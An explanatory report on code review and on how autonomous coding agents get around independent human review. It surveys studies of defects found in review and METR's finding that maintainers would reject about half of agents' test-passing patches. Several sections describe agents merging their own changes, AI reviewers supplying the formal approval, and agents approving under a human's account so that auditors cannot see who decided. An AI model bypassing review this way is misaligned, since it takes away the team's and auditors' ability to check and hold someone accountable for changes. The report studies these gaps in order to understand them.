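# What human code review catches that autonomous coding agents skip past

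## What is code review, and what does an agent skip when it bypasses it?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a software change before it joins the team's shared code. Programmers have practised it in some form since the 1970s, first in formal meetings and now mostly through web tools where a colleague comments on the change line by line. They do it to find mistakes, but also to learn what their colleagues are building, keep the code consistent and make sure that nobody alters a product alone. A coding agent, a program built around a language model, can write and submit a change itself, and some of these changes join the shared code before a second person has read them.

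### The life of a change

A team keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every edit to them. To change something, a programmer makes a branch, an isolated copy of the code, and edits the files there. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her edits to the main copy. On GitHub, a widely used repository host, each pull request has a single page with a description, a discussion, the results of automated checks and a diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

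The diff lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Reviewers mostly read the diff, so they see little of the surrounding code. If the change adds a function that duplicates one in another file, the existing function does not appear in the diff, and only a reviewer who remembers it will object.

Automated checks run on every pull request. They include builds, style checks and tests, which run the code and compare the result with what the test's author expected. Meanwhile, a reviewer reads the change and comments on it, the author revises it, and the checks run again. Once the reviewer is satisfied and approves the change, someone merges it into the shared code. If the change later causes trouble, the team can revert it. On GitHub, this means opening a new pull request that undoes the merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*. Researchers use reverts as a sign that a change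 was bad, but the sign is rough because a team can fix a bad change with another edit instead of reverting it.

No step in this sequence requires anyone to read the code unless the team turns that requirement on. Teams usually do so with a protected branch, where an administrator sets how many approvals a pull request needs and which checks must pass. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators are exempt from the rules unless someone ticks a box to include them, a required check counts as satisfied even if the system skipped it, and an approval survives later edits to the diff unless the team has chosen to cancel stale approvals. A team can also require a pull request for every change without requiring a review, so a merged pull request is not evidence that anyone read it. GitHub added that option in 2021 for teams that wanted pull requests only for tracking or for running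 checks, as it explained in *Require pull requests without requiring reviews*.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal code review began at IBM, where Fagan described a five-step procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976): an overview for the team, private preparation, an inspection meeting, rework by the author, and a follow-up to confirm that every error had been fixed. Four people took part: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the programmer who had written the code, and a tester. They learned about the program beforehand only so that they could find errors in the meeting, which had no other purpose. There, a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrased the material aloud while the others asked questions. The moderator noted each error with its type and severity, and the team moved on without looking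 for a fix. Meetings lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that.

Fagan scored an inspection by dividing the errors it found by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Studies of AI reviewers now call much the same ratio recall, the share of known defects that a reviewer reports. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of one COBOL program found 82 percent of the errors known after six months of use. This high score comes from a single program of 4,439 statements, and the total includes only errors that somebody noticed. The method also took a lot of time. Fagan estimated that a full cycle on systems code with a four-person team took about 90 to 100 person-hours.

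Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, blame cumbersome meetings for the limited spread of inspections. They use "modern code review" for the later practice of reading code informally, through a tool, as a regular part of the work. Open-source projects also reviewed code without meetings. Until the late 2000s, most large ones used mailing lists or issue trackers to review patches, according to *Modern Code Review*, a study of the practice at Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018). Later tools showed the diff and the discussion side by side, and reviewers could work through them at different times and in different places.

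Sadowski and colleagues describe Google's code review process as lighter than most, with small changes and usually a single reviewer. One of the company's first employees told them that Google introduced it mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, a benefit that Fagan's inspectors would have regarded as a by-product.

### What a coding agent does differently

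An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. She still decides which files to change, when to run the tests and what to submit. A coding agent takes over those decisions. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop that can read and write files, run commands and tests, look at the results and try again until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. Its user may type one sentence and get back a finished pull request that changes a dozen files.

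Agents differ in the identity they work under. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs in a sandbox, can push only to branches with its own prefix, and lists the developer who requested the work as co-author of each edit (Microsoft, *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*). Other agents run on a developer's machine and act through that developer's login. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where no agent had its own GitHub identity, so GitHub attributed whatever the agents did to staff.

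The reviewer may be the first person to read an agent's change, whereas a programmer who accepts lines from an autocomplete tool has at least glanced at them before review.

### The four functions of review

Code review finds defects, spreads knowledge of the code, enforces a project's norms, and has a second person authorise the change. Norms are the conventions that keep code uniform, such as rules for naming variables or using the same library for the same job.

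The first three come from studies, including Bacchelli and Bird's, of why developers review code and what their reviews produce. Developers' expectations also depend on who is reviewing whom. In the Google study, as Reid summarises it in *Modern code review*, reviews involving new team members were about education and norms, reviews between established teammates were about education and preventing accidents, and reviews between different teams were about gatekeeping.

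Gatekeeping is close to authorisation, but the main evidence that review serves to authorise changes is how organisations use it. They configure branches to block unapproved changes. They also show approvals to auditors as evidence of separation of duties, the principle that one person should not be able to both make and approve a change. Manji's startup, which handles confidential financial documents, chose approvals as its evidence for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls over its systems and data. Even Monperrus, who argues that agents should replace human reviewers for the vast majority of changes, would keep human approval for regulated code, where the law requires a named person to be accountable.

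Authorisation differs from the other functions because it depends on who gives the approval. Finding a defect takes a careful reading, and it hardly matters whose. A colleague who skims the diff and clicks the button meets the approval requirement while doing almost nothing for the other three functions, and an outsider with no power to approve may leave the comment that prevents an outage.

### An invented example: retrying a payment

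Suppose an online shop takes payments by calling an outside provider. Sometimes the provider doesn't answer within ten seconds, so the call times out and the customer sees an error. A developer asks a coding agent to make the checkout more reliable. The agent wraps the payment call in a loop that tries up to three times. It also writes a test in which a fake provider times out twice and accepts the third call, and the shop must then mark the order as paid. All the automated checks pass.

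After a timeout, however, the shop doesn't know whether the payment went through. The provider may have charged the card but its reply got lost, in which case a second attempt charges the customer again. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 payments a day, 50 of them time out, and in 20 of those the provider had already taken the money. The old code showed those 20 customers an error for an order they had paid for, and the new code can charge them twice. The usual remedy is to send the same unique label with every attempt at a payment, so that the provider recognises repeats and doesn't charge for them.

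The agent's test could not have exposed the double charge, because its fake provider never takes the money before timing out, and the test checks whether the order is paid without counting the charges. A reviewer who had worked on payments might well ask what happens if the first attempt succeeded. The double charge is a functional defect, a fault that makes the software behave wrongly.

A reviewer who knew the codebase might also object that the agent wrote its own retry loop when the shop already has a helper function for retries, which waits longer before each new attempt and records every failure. The duplicate is a maintainability issue, meaning that the software's behaviour is acceptable for now but the code is harder to change. A programmer who later corrects the retry policy in the helper will miss the copy in the checkout. The diff contains only the new loop, so a reviewer has to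 remember the helper to notice the duplication.

Skipping review also means that fewer people on the team know about the change. With the retry added, a failing checkout can take 30 seconds instead of ten, and a single order can produce three requests to the provider. If only the agent's user knows about the retry, the engineer on call will have to work out where the extra requests come from, and the support desk will have no explanation for customers who complain of paying twice. This adds a little to the team's comprehension debt, the gap between what a team understands of its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. A reviewer would have narrowed that gap by reading the change, even without finding anything wrong.

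Finally, the finance department may ask who decided that the shop should charge a card again after a timeout. The developer asked for a reliable checkout and never considered the question. The agent made the decision, and nobody can hold an agent to account. If a second person had approved the change, the finance department could at least ask that person why they agreed to it.

### How a change gets past independent review

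Independent human review means that a person reads and approves a change they neither wrote nor prompted an agent to write. The payment retry could bypass this review in several ways, and each loses something different.

In the simplest case, nobody reviews the retry. If the team doesn't require approval, the agent or its user can merge it as soon as the checks pass, skipping all four functions of review.

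An AI reviewer may read the change even if no person does. An AI reviewer is a language model or agent that comments on a change it is asked to review, whoever wrote it, and it might flag the double charge. "No human review" therefore doesn't mean "no review", and a count that combines the two is misleading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) separates them by sorting pull requests into those with no review, with AI reviewers only, with human reviewers only, and with both. The AI reviewer may be the same model that wrote the retry, which makes this self-review. Some teams run self-review in the session that produced the code. Others run a fresh-context review, which uses a new session that has not seen the conversation in which the model wrote the code.

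A second team member learns about the retry from an AI reviewer's comments only by reading them. But the AI reviewer can now supply the formal approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's announcement, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. A shop that turned it on for its checkout code could follow its own approval rule and still merge the retry without a second person reviewing it.

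The approver may also be the developer who prompted the agent. Such a human review can be careful, but it is hardly independent. The developer who asked for a more reliable checkout already wants the retry and may share the agent's misunderstanding of what a timeout means. Researchers can count this person as a reviewer or as the author, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's or less. For its own agent, GitHub treats the prompter as something like an author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the prompter's approval does not count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve. Teams that use other agents have to set up an equivalent rule themselves.

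A bypass is hardest to detect when an agent's approval is recorded as a person's. Manji, the technical lead at the startup, had agents that reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals through his account. He made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents. GitHub recorded them all as his approvals, and he kept no record of which decisions were his. If the payment retry had gone through that process, an auditor would have found a colleague's name on the change and Manji's on the approval, but could not have told from GitHub whether Manji had ever seen the change.

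## What defects do human reviewers find, and what do they miss?

Developers review code mainly to find defects, but most of their comments are about other things. Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44 percent and among the top three for 78 percent. Code improvement, which covers readability, consistency and leftover code but not correctness, was the top reason for 39 percent.

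### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird took 200 discussion threads from Microsoft's review tool and sorted the 570 comments by subject. The most common subject was code improvements, with 165 comments (29 percent). Questions and answers about what a change did and why came second. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14 percent), and 65 of those were about logic, such as a wrong condition in an if statement. Most were about simple slips, like a corner case the author had forgotten. Six comments were about high-level problems and five were about security.

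The percentages are rough. The sample included only threads with at least two comments, so it left out every case where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Each reply also counted as a comment, so a long argument about a variable name could count for more than a one-line report of a crash.

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, gave similar figures from their work at Microsoft. About 15 percent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least 50 percent concerned maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and doesn't describe the sample. Its title also overstates its claim, which is only that reviews often fail to find defects serious enough to block a change.

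The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues that the 15 percent figure doesn't measure how many of the bugs reviewers catch. Suppose a change contains two bugs and a reviewer leaves 14 comments, two of them about those bugs. Defects make up 14 percent of the comments, and the reviewer has found every one. If the change had contained 20 bugs, the same comments would still give 14 percent, but the reviewer would have found only a tenth of the bugs.

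Comment counts, including Bacchelli and Bird's figure, show only how reviewers divide their attention. They can't give a detection rate, because that requires knowing how many defects the code contained. Fagan estimated that number from the errors that surfaced later. CRBugBench, a benchmark that compares people and agents as reviewers, also aims to measure detection.

### Maintainability issues outnumber functional defects

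Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60 percent of a product's defects, but argue that such a number means little unless we know which types of defects it covers. Most earlier studies had counted only functional defects, so they ignored much of what reviewers found.

Mäntylä and Lassenius therefore classified every defect. They recorded nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and collected the defect logs of 23 reviews by students on a university course. At the company, one to four reviewers read the code before meeting to discuss it, so these reviews were more like Fagan's inspections than comments on a pull request. The company reviews yielded 388 defects and the student reviews 371.

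The paper's main figure is that 75 percent of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior. Excluding reviewers' findings that were false positives, maintainability issues made up 77 percent of the company's defects and 85 percent of the students'. The three-to-one ratio usually quoted from the paper is therefore slightly low for the company and much too low for the students, whose ratio was nearly six to one.

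Testing explains part of the imbalance. The company's programmers had quickly tested each change before the meeting, and the students had run unit tests, so some functional defects were gone before anyone reviewed the code. The same is true of a pull request that has passed its automated checks. When the researchers couldn't tell whether a defect affected behaviour, they counted it as functional, which reduced the imbalance.

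Only about a tenth of the maintainability issues concerned layout, such as spacing, and a formatting program can fix nearly all of those. At the company, roughly a third concerned documentation, chiefly names and code comments, and 55 percent concerned structure. Structural issues included functions in the wrong module, code that never ran, and code that reimplemented something already available. The duplicate retry loop in the payment example belongs in this last group, which a formatting program can't fix.

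Such issues cost money later. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment in which Bandi and colleagues compared two programs with the same function but different structures. Adding a feature took 28 percent longer in the worse-structured program, and fixing an error took 36 percent longer.

Comments and meeting notes record what reviewers objected to, which may differ from what authors fixed. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) compared the code authors submitted with the code reviewers finally accepted, and classified every difference. The study needed projects that reviewed every change. More than 30 open-source projects claimed some kind of review policy, but the researchers found only two that kept to it: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules.

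Beller and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes by hand. Maintainability accounted for about 81 percent of changes in a random sample of ConQAT tasks, 75 percent in the 100 most recent ConQAT tasks, and 69 percent in GROMACS. Across these samples, maintainability changes outnumbered the rest by roughly three to one. The agreement is striking because the two projects use different programming languages and review procedures, and because Beller and colleagues counted edits, whereas Mäntylä and Lassenius had counted objections.

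Authors and their reviewers dropped 7 percent of the comments in the random ConQAT sample and 35 percent in GROMACS without acting on them. Between 10 and 22 percent of the edits did not respond to any comment. ConQAT's developers explained that authors made nearly all of these edits on their own initiative, and only on tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something. A reviewer's objection may prompt an author to reread the whole change, so counting comments may understate what review achieves.

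The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* describes a study of seven open-source projects in which researchers judged that 38 percent of the defects found in review could be detected automatically. A team that relied on automated checks alone would have missed the rest.

### Does more review mean fewer bugs later?

If reviewers stop a meaningful number of functional defects, the parts of a program that get more review should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for working with images. They treated each directory of code as a component. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release and calculated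 coverage, the share of changes with a recorded review.

Their counts allow a simple comparison between components with complete coverage and the rest.

| Release | Complete coverage: components with a later defect | Incomplete coverage: components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
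| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full review was associated with fewer defective components in Qt and more in ITK. VTK had too few fully reviewed components to support a conclusion. But a raw comparison doesn't account for differences between components. A large component that many people edit will probably have more defects even if the team reviews it carefully.

McIntosh and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate how defects vary with coverage among components that are alike in size, past defects, number of authors and similar traits. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but the association was statistically significant only in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. For a typical component in Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect when coverage was below 60 percent. Qt 5.1.0 has the widest gap in the table, but coverage had no significant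 effect there after adjusting for the other traits.

Coverage is also a generous measure, since it counts a change as reviewed even if only its author approved it. McIntosh and colleagues therefore examined how much reviewing took place in components with complete coverage. They measured the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share that drew no discussion, and the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour. Too few VTK components remained for this analysis. In the other three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. Self-approval, the nearest thing in these data to an agent merging its own work, was associated with defects only in Qt 5.0.0. The effect there was large, with the model predicting five additional defects in components where authors alone had approved at least 84 percent of the changes.

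McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) added reviewers' expertise in an extended version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, and reported that it too was significantly linked to quality.

A later study did not support the link between code review measures and post-release defects. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on Qt data obtained from McIntosh, then applied it to several releases of Google's Chrome browser. They fitted each model with and without the review measures. Including the measures raised the share of variation in defects that the model explained from about 61 to 62 percent for Qt 5.0 and from 64 to 66 percent for Qt 5.1.

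The individual measures were also inconsistent across releases and projects. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but the analysis discarded them as redundant in Qt 5.0. Typical discussion length mattered in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. McIntosh, who discussed the results with the researchers, said he had never believed that review measures could outweigh traditional ones such as size.

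Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, which models how all the measures depend on one another rather than treating them as competing explanations of defects. In the network for both projects combined, only three measures were directly connected to later defects: a component's past defects, its size, and the number of people who had made only a few of its changes. Review measures were connected to later defects only through other measures.

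### Why the correlations don't settle the question

Teams don't assign reviews at random, so a link between review and bugs can have causes other than review. Krutauz and colleagues found that in Chrome 39, a directory with fewer than ten reviews had an 18 percent chance of a defect after release, while a directory with 36 or more had a 70 percent chance. The reviews are unlikely to have caused the defects. A busy directory receives more changes, and each change brings both a review and another chance to introduce a defect.

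The same problem can make review look more useful than it is. Many of the Qt changes approved without discussion were in components that kept old programs working with the new version. McIntosh and colleagues suspected that the team had turned its attention to newer features. If so, neglect could explain both the lack of discussion and the bugs, and a few more comments might have changed little. Nine Qt components for serial port communication had many defects and almost no recorded reviews, but developers had started them in an incubation area for early work, and new code may well have had more bugs anyway.

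Regression is supposed to remove such influences, but it works poorly here because the measures rise and fall together. Large components have more authors, changes, past defects and reviews. Researchers have to drop some of these measures before fitting the model, and Krutauz and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on which ones were dropped. Adjusting for past defects can also hide a real benefit of review. If years of careful review have kept a component's defect count low, the effect of review may show up in the model as an effect of that low count.

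Another reason the replication doesn't prove review useless is that Chrome requires a review for every change. Krutauz and colleagues did not include coverage among their eleven review measures, and instead compared code that got more reviewing effort with code that got less. Their results weaken the claim that longer discussions and slower approvals lead to fewer bugs, but they don't show what happens when a team stops reviewing altogether, which is the effect of an agent bypassing review. A team could test this by merging a random half of its changes unreviewed, but it would have good reason not to.

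### Vulnerabilities in plain sight

Experiments avoid these difficulties because the researchers plant the defects and know what there is to find. In several experiments they planted security vulnerabilities, and reviewers did poorly at finding them.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines from a system for managing employees' holidays. Most were professional developers, and 105 had at least three years' experience. The change accepted user input without checking it. In one version, the input went straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types in a fragment of a database command and the program runs it. In the other version, the program didn't check the limits of a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Reviewers could see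 all the information they needed to notice either problem.

The participants first reviewed the code without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. A significant number of those who had missed it now found it, but 60 participants (41 percent) still did not. SQL injection, a textbook attack, was much easier to detect than the unchecked number. The reviewers apparently recognised a familiar pattern more readily than they worked out how somebody might abuse the code.

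The improvement after the warning suggested that some reviewers had the knowledge but weren't looking. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested that idea on 150 people in *Less is More*. They planted two vulnerabilities, an outdated encryption method and an error message that revealed sensitive information. One group received ordinary review instructions, a second was asked to focus on security, and two more got the security instruction plus a checklist. One of the checklists was short and tailored to the planted vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made detection eight times as likely, and neither checklist added a significant improvement.

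Reviewers who aren't asked to look for vulnerabilities therefore can't be relied on to find them, and in practice reviewers seldom mention security. It came up in five of the 570 review comments Bacchelli and Bird studied, just under 1 percent. Braz and colleagues cite a study by di Biase and colleagues that found about the same share in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. However, the participants in both experiments were reading a stranger's code for a product they had no stake in. A member of the product's own team might try harder, or might have less time.

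Adding reviewers may help, but it takes more of people's time. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) had people search web applications for SQL injection vulnerabilities. According to Braz and colleagues' summary of that study, manual review was not very effective and could become impractical because finding a single vulnerability might take several reviewers. Results from observational studies conflict on whether more reviewers make code safer. Thompson and Wagner examined more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that review reduces security bugs, while Meneely and colleagues found evidence in Chromium against the view that extra reviews and reviewers help.

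### Large changes and unfamiliar code

The planted vulnerabilities sat in short, self-contained changes. In everyday work, reviewers also face long diffs and code they have never seen before.

Czerwonka and colleagues found that the more files a review contained, the smaller the share of comments the change's author considered useful, although the decline became noticeable only at 20 changed files or more. This is indirect evidence about defects, because a comment about a name can count as useful, and a correct warning that the author ignored can count as useless. Reviewers' attention may run out because reviewing takes so much time. In a survey they cite, developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes.

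Familiarity had a larger effect. When reviewers commented on a part of the codebase for the first time, authors found only 33 percent of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67 percent, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. A team that replaces a missing reviewer with someone new to the code can therefore expect a smaller share of useful comments for the first few reviews.

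The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed attributed this to the difficulty of understanding the change, which they said was the hardest part of reviewing. Survey respondents said finding defects demanded more understanding than any other goal of review. Nine in ten said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and one explained that even a small change could require reading far more code than the diff contained. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs outside their own code. File owners tended to find subtler problems and comment on the approach instead of the style.

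A reviewer can miss a defect because the evidence is outside the diff. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty list where it used to report an error. The diff looks harmless, but another program relies on that error to stop a payment. Only someone who knows about that program, or who searches for every use of the function, will notice the problem.

Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) offers recent evidence that such bugs get through review. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, used its own product to look for bugs in pull requests that people and automated tools had already reviewed. Human developers later fixed many of the bugs it found, confirming that they were real. Qodo attributes the misses to reviewing each change in isolation from the rest of the codebase, an explanation that favours its product. This fits what Microsoft's developers said years earlier, but the study doesn't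 establish it. The study also can't give a detection rate for reviewers in 2026, because Qodo looked for bugs that reviewers had missed and didn't count those they had caught.

### What a team gives up without a reviewer

Dividing Beller and colleagues' edit totals by the number of tasks in each sample gives a rough average of one or two functional edits and two to seven maintainability edits per task during review. A functional edit is not always a bug fix, because the researchers put doubtful cases in that group. The code's authors also thought of some of the edits themselves.

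Edits were spread unevenly across tasks, which the averages don't show. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks went through review without any edit, and one GROMACS task accounted for 93 of that project's 216 edits. A team that let an agent skip review would often have no identifiable loss, but it would occasionally miss many corrections, and it couldn't tell in advance which changes needed them.

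Review therefore catches only a modest share of functional defects, and does so unevenly. Reviewers find forgotten cases and faulty conditions, especially in code they know. They miss many vulnerabilities unless asked to look for them, and when a bug depends on distant code, only the person who wrote the distant code may notice it.

Review is better at catching maintainability issues, but the three-to-one ratio alone doesn't prove it, because these studies counted only the issues reviewers found and not the maintainability issues they missed. Review is more valuable here because there are no alternatives. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that tests run the software, so they cannot detect a fault that leaves its behaviour unchanged.

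If nobody reviewed the change in the payment example, a better test could still expose the double charge, or a customer would complain about it. The duplicate retry loop wouldn't cause any test failures or complaints, so the team would have little reason to look for it.

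## What do reviewers find wrong with agents' code that passes its tests?

Reviewers find code that doesn't solve the problem, code that breaks something the tests don't cover, and code that works but doesn't fit the project. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an experiment in which open-source maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed automated tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected roughly half of the patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

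### METR's experiment with maintainers

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the tests. A model's score is the share of issues it solves.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether good patches were failing the tests, and found that this had happened on only one of the 27 issues those patches addressed. It therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any patch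 that failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

Maintainers can also reject good patches, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90 percent of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

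Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of patches known to be good enough, so METR used that rate as a baseline. Suppose a model passes the tests on 58 of 100 issues, and maintainers would accept its patches on 23. The raw gap is 35 percentage points. METR divides 23 by 0.68, which gives about 34 and reduces the gap to 24 points. The gaps in this example are close to METR's averages across the five models, 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with good patches from agents as with good patches from people, which is plausible because they didn't know who had written them.

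METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. Some patches failed on core functionality, meaning they didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. Others resolved the issue but broke other code in the project. The mildest group, code quality, covered patches that were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, although many of its failures were now only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. An agent can therefore make fewer functional mistakes while reviewers still find plenty to object to.

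### How far the result extends

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. The 47 human patches were the final versions from that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But if a team lets agents merge their own work, the first attempt that passes the tests goes into the shared code.

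Other conditions differed from ordinary review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which had been in their projects for years. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The changes were small, with the human solutions averaging about 17 lines. The experiment covered only three projects, though the gap appeared in all of them.

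The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Across all five, maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, a difference that was not significant at the 5 percent level. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a gap existed in 2025, but only weak evidence about whether it was growing.

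### Why passing tests is not enough

A test covers only the cases its author thought of. SWE-bench at least uses tests that the agent didn't write. In an ordinary pull request, the agent often writes both the code and the tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark meant to catch more of what a maintainer would object to. They built it at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and cite METR's experiments as evidence that earlier benchmarks reward patches maintainers would refuse. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria for a mergeable solution, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any one of them. Tests cover behaviour, other automatic checks cover formatting and the size of the diff, and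 a language model judges code quality against the maintainer's instructions.

One task shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail review. A project printed warnings from many places in its code, and the agent had to route them all through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, so both versions would pass a test of the output. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

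FrontierCode also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works. The check is useful, but the agent's test in the payment example would satisfy it. That test fails on the old checkout, which gives up after one timeout, and passes on the new one, even though the new one can double-charge customers.

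### What reviewers write on real pull requests

With benchmarks, researchers know which patches passed. Evidence from real pull requests is messier because reviewers also comment on changes that failed their checks, but it includes many more comments.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 comments that reviewers left on specific lines of 3,177 agent pull requests. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of work by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Haider and Zimmermann derived 12 themes and had a language model assign one to each comment.

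Functional correctness, logic changes and feature development together formed the largest theme, with 38.5 percent of comments. Restructuring and removing redundant code accounted for 14 percent, documentation for 11.4 percent and style for 10.3 percent. Requests for the author to undo or restore something made up another 10 percent. Testing followed at around 5 percent, then dependencies (3.3 percent), security (2.9 percent) and build settings (2.5 percent). Performance, the automated workflow and command-line tools each made up about 1 percent or less.

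The 38.5 percent can't be compared directly with the 14 percent of comments about defects that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, so the gap doesn't show that agents write buggier code. Haider and Zimmermann's largest theme includes suggestions about the approach or a missing feature, which Bacchelli and Bird might not have counted as defects. Some of the comments may also have come from AI reviewers, since the paper describes no step that removed them. The labels are only approximate. On a test set of 571 comments, the model's labels matched a human annotator's 79 percent of the time.

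Security was the main theme in 5.6 percent of rejected pull requests and 3.1 percent of merged ones, and build settings were also a more common theme in rejected ones. Documentation showed the opposite pattern, at 12.5 percent of merged pull requests and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers ask for better documentation when they already think the code is sound. If so, a request for changes can be a good sign. These differences are small, and with 12 themes to compare, some could be due to chance.

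None of the themes is specifically about knowledge of the rest of the codebase, such as the existing retry helper in the payment example. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for that knowledge in 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories, excluding comments by bots. He checked automatically whether each comment named something that already existed outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used another function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

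Farrag found such references in 6.5 percent of comments. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references, including any to "the helper we already have" that don't name the helper. The odds of a reference rose by about 35 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. This may be because any one change covers less of a larger codebase, leaving reviewers more to point out.

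Reviewers give both agents and human contributors knowledge from outside the diff. Farrag expected agents to need more of these pointers than people, but found no robust difference in the same repositories. The comparison is less clear because many agent pull requests are submitted under the account of a developer who knows the project and may have corrected the agent first.

Farrag, summarizing work by Watanabe and colleagues, reports that pull requests written with Claude Code needed revision mainly for bug fixes, documentation and the project's own standards. He also cites a study of the Python project crewAI by Huang and colleagues, which found that agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code.

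### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

A rejected pull request is often no clearer a sign of bad code than a comment, because projects close pull requests for many reasons and frequently don't say why.

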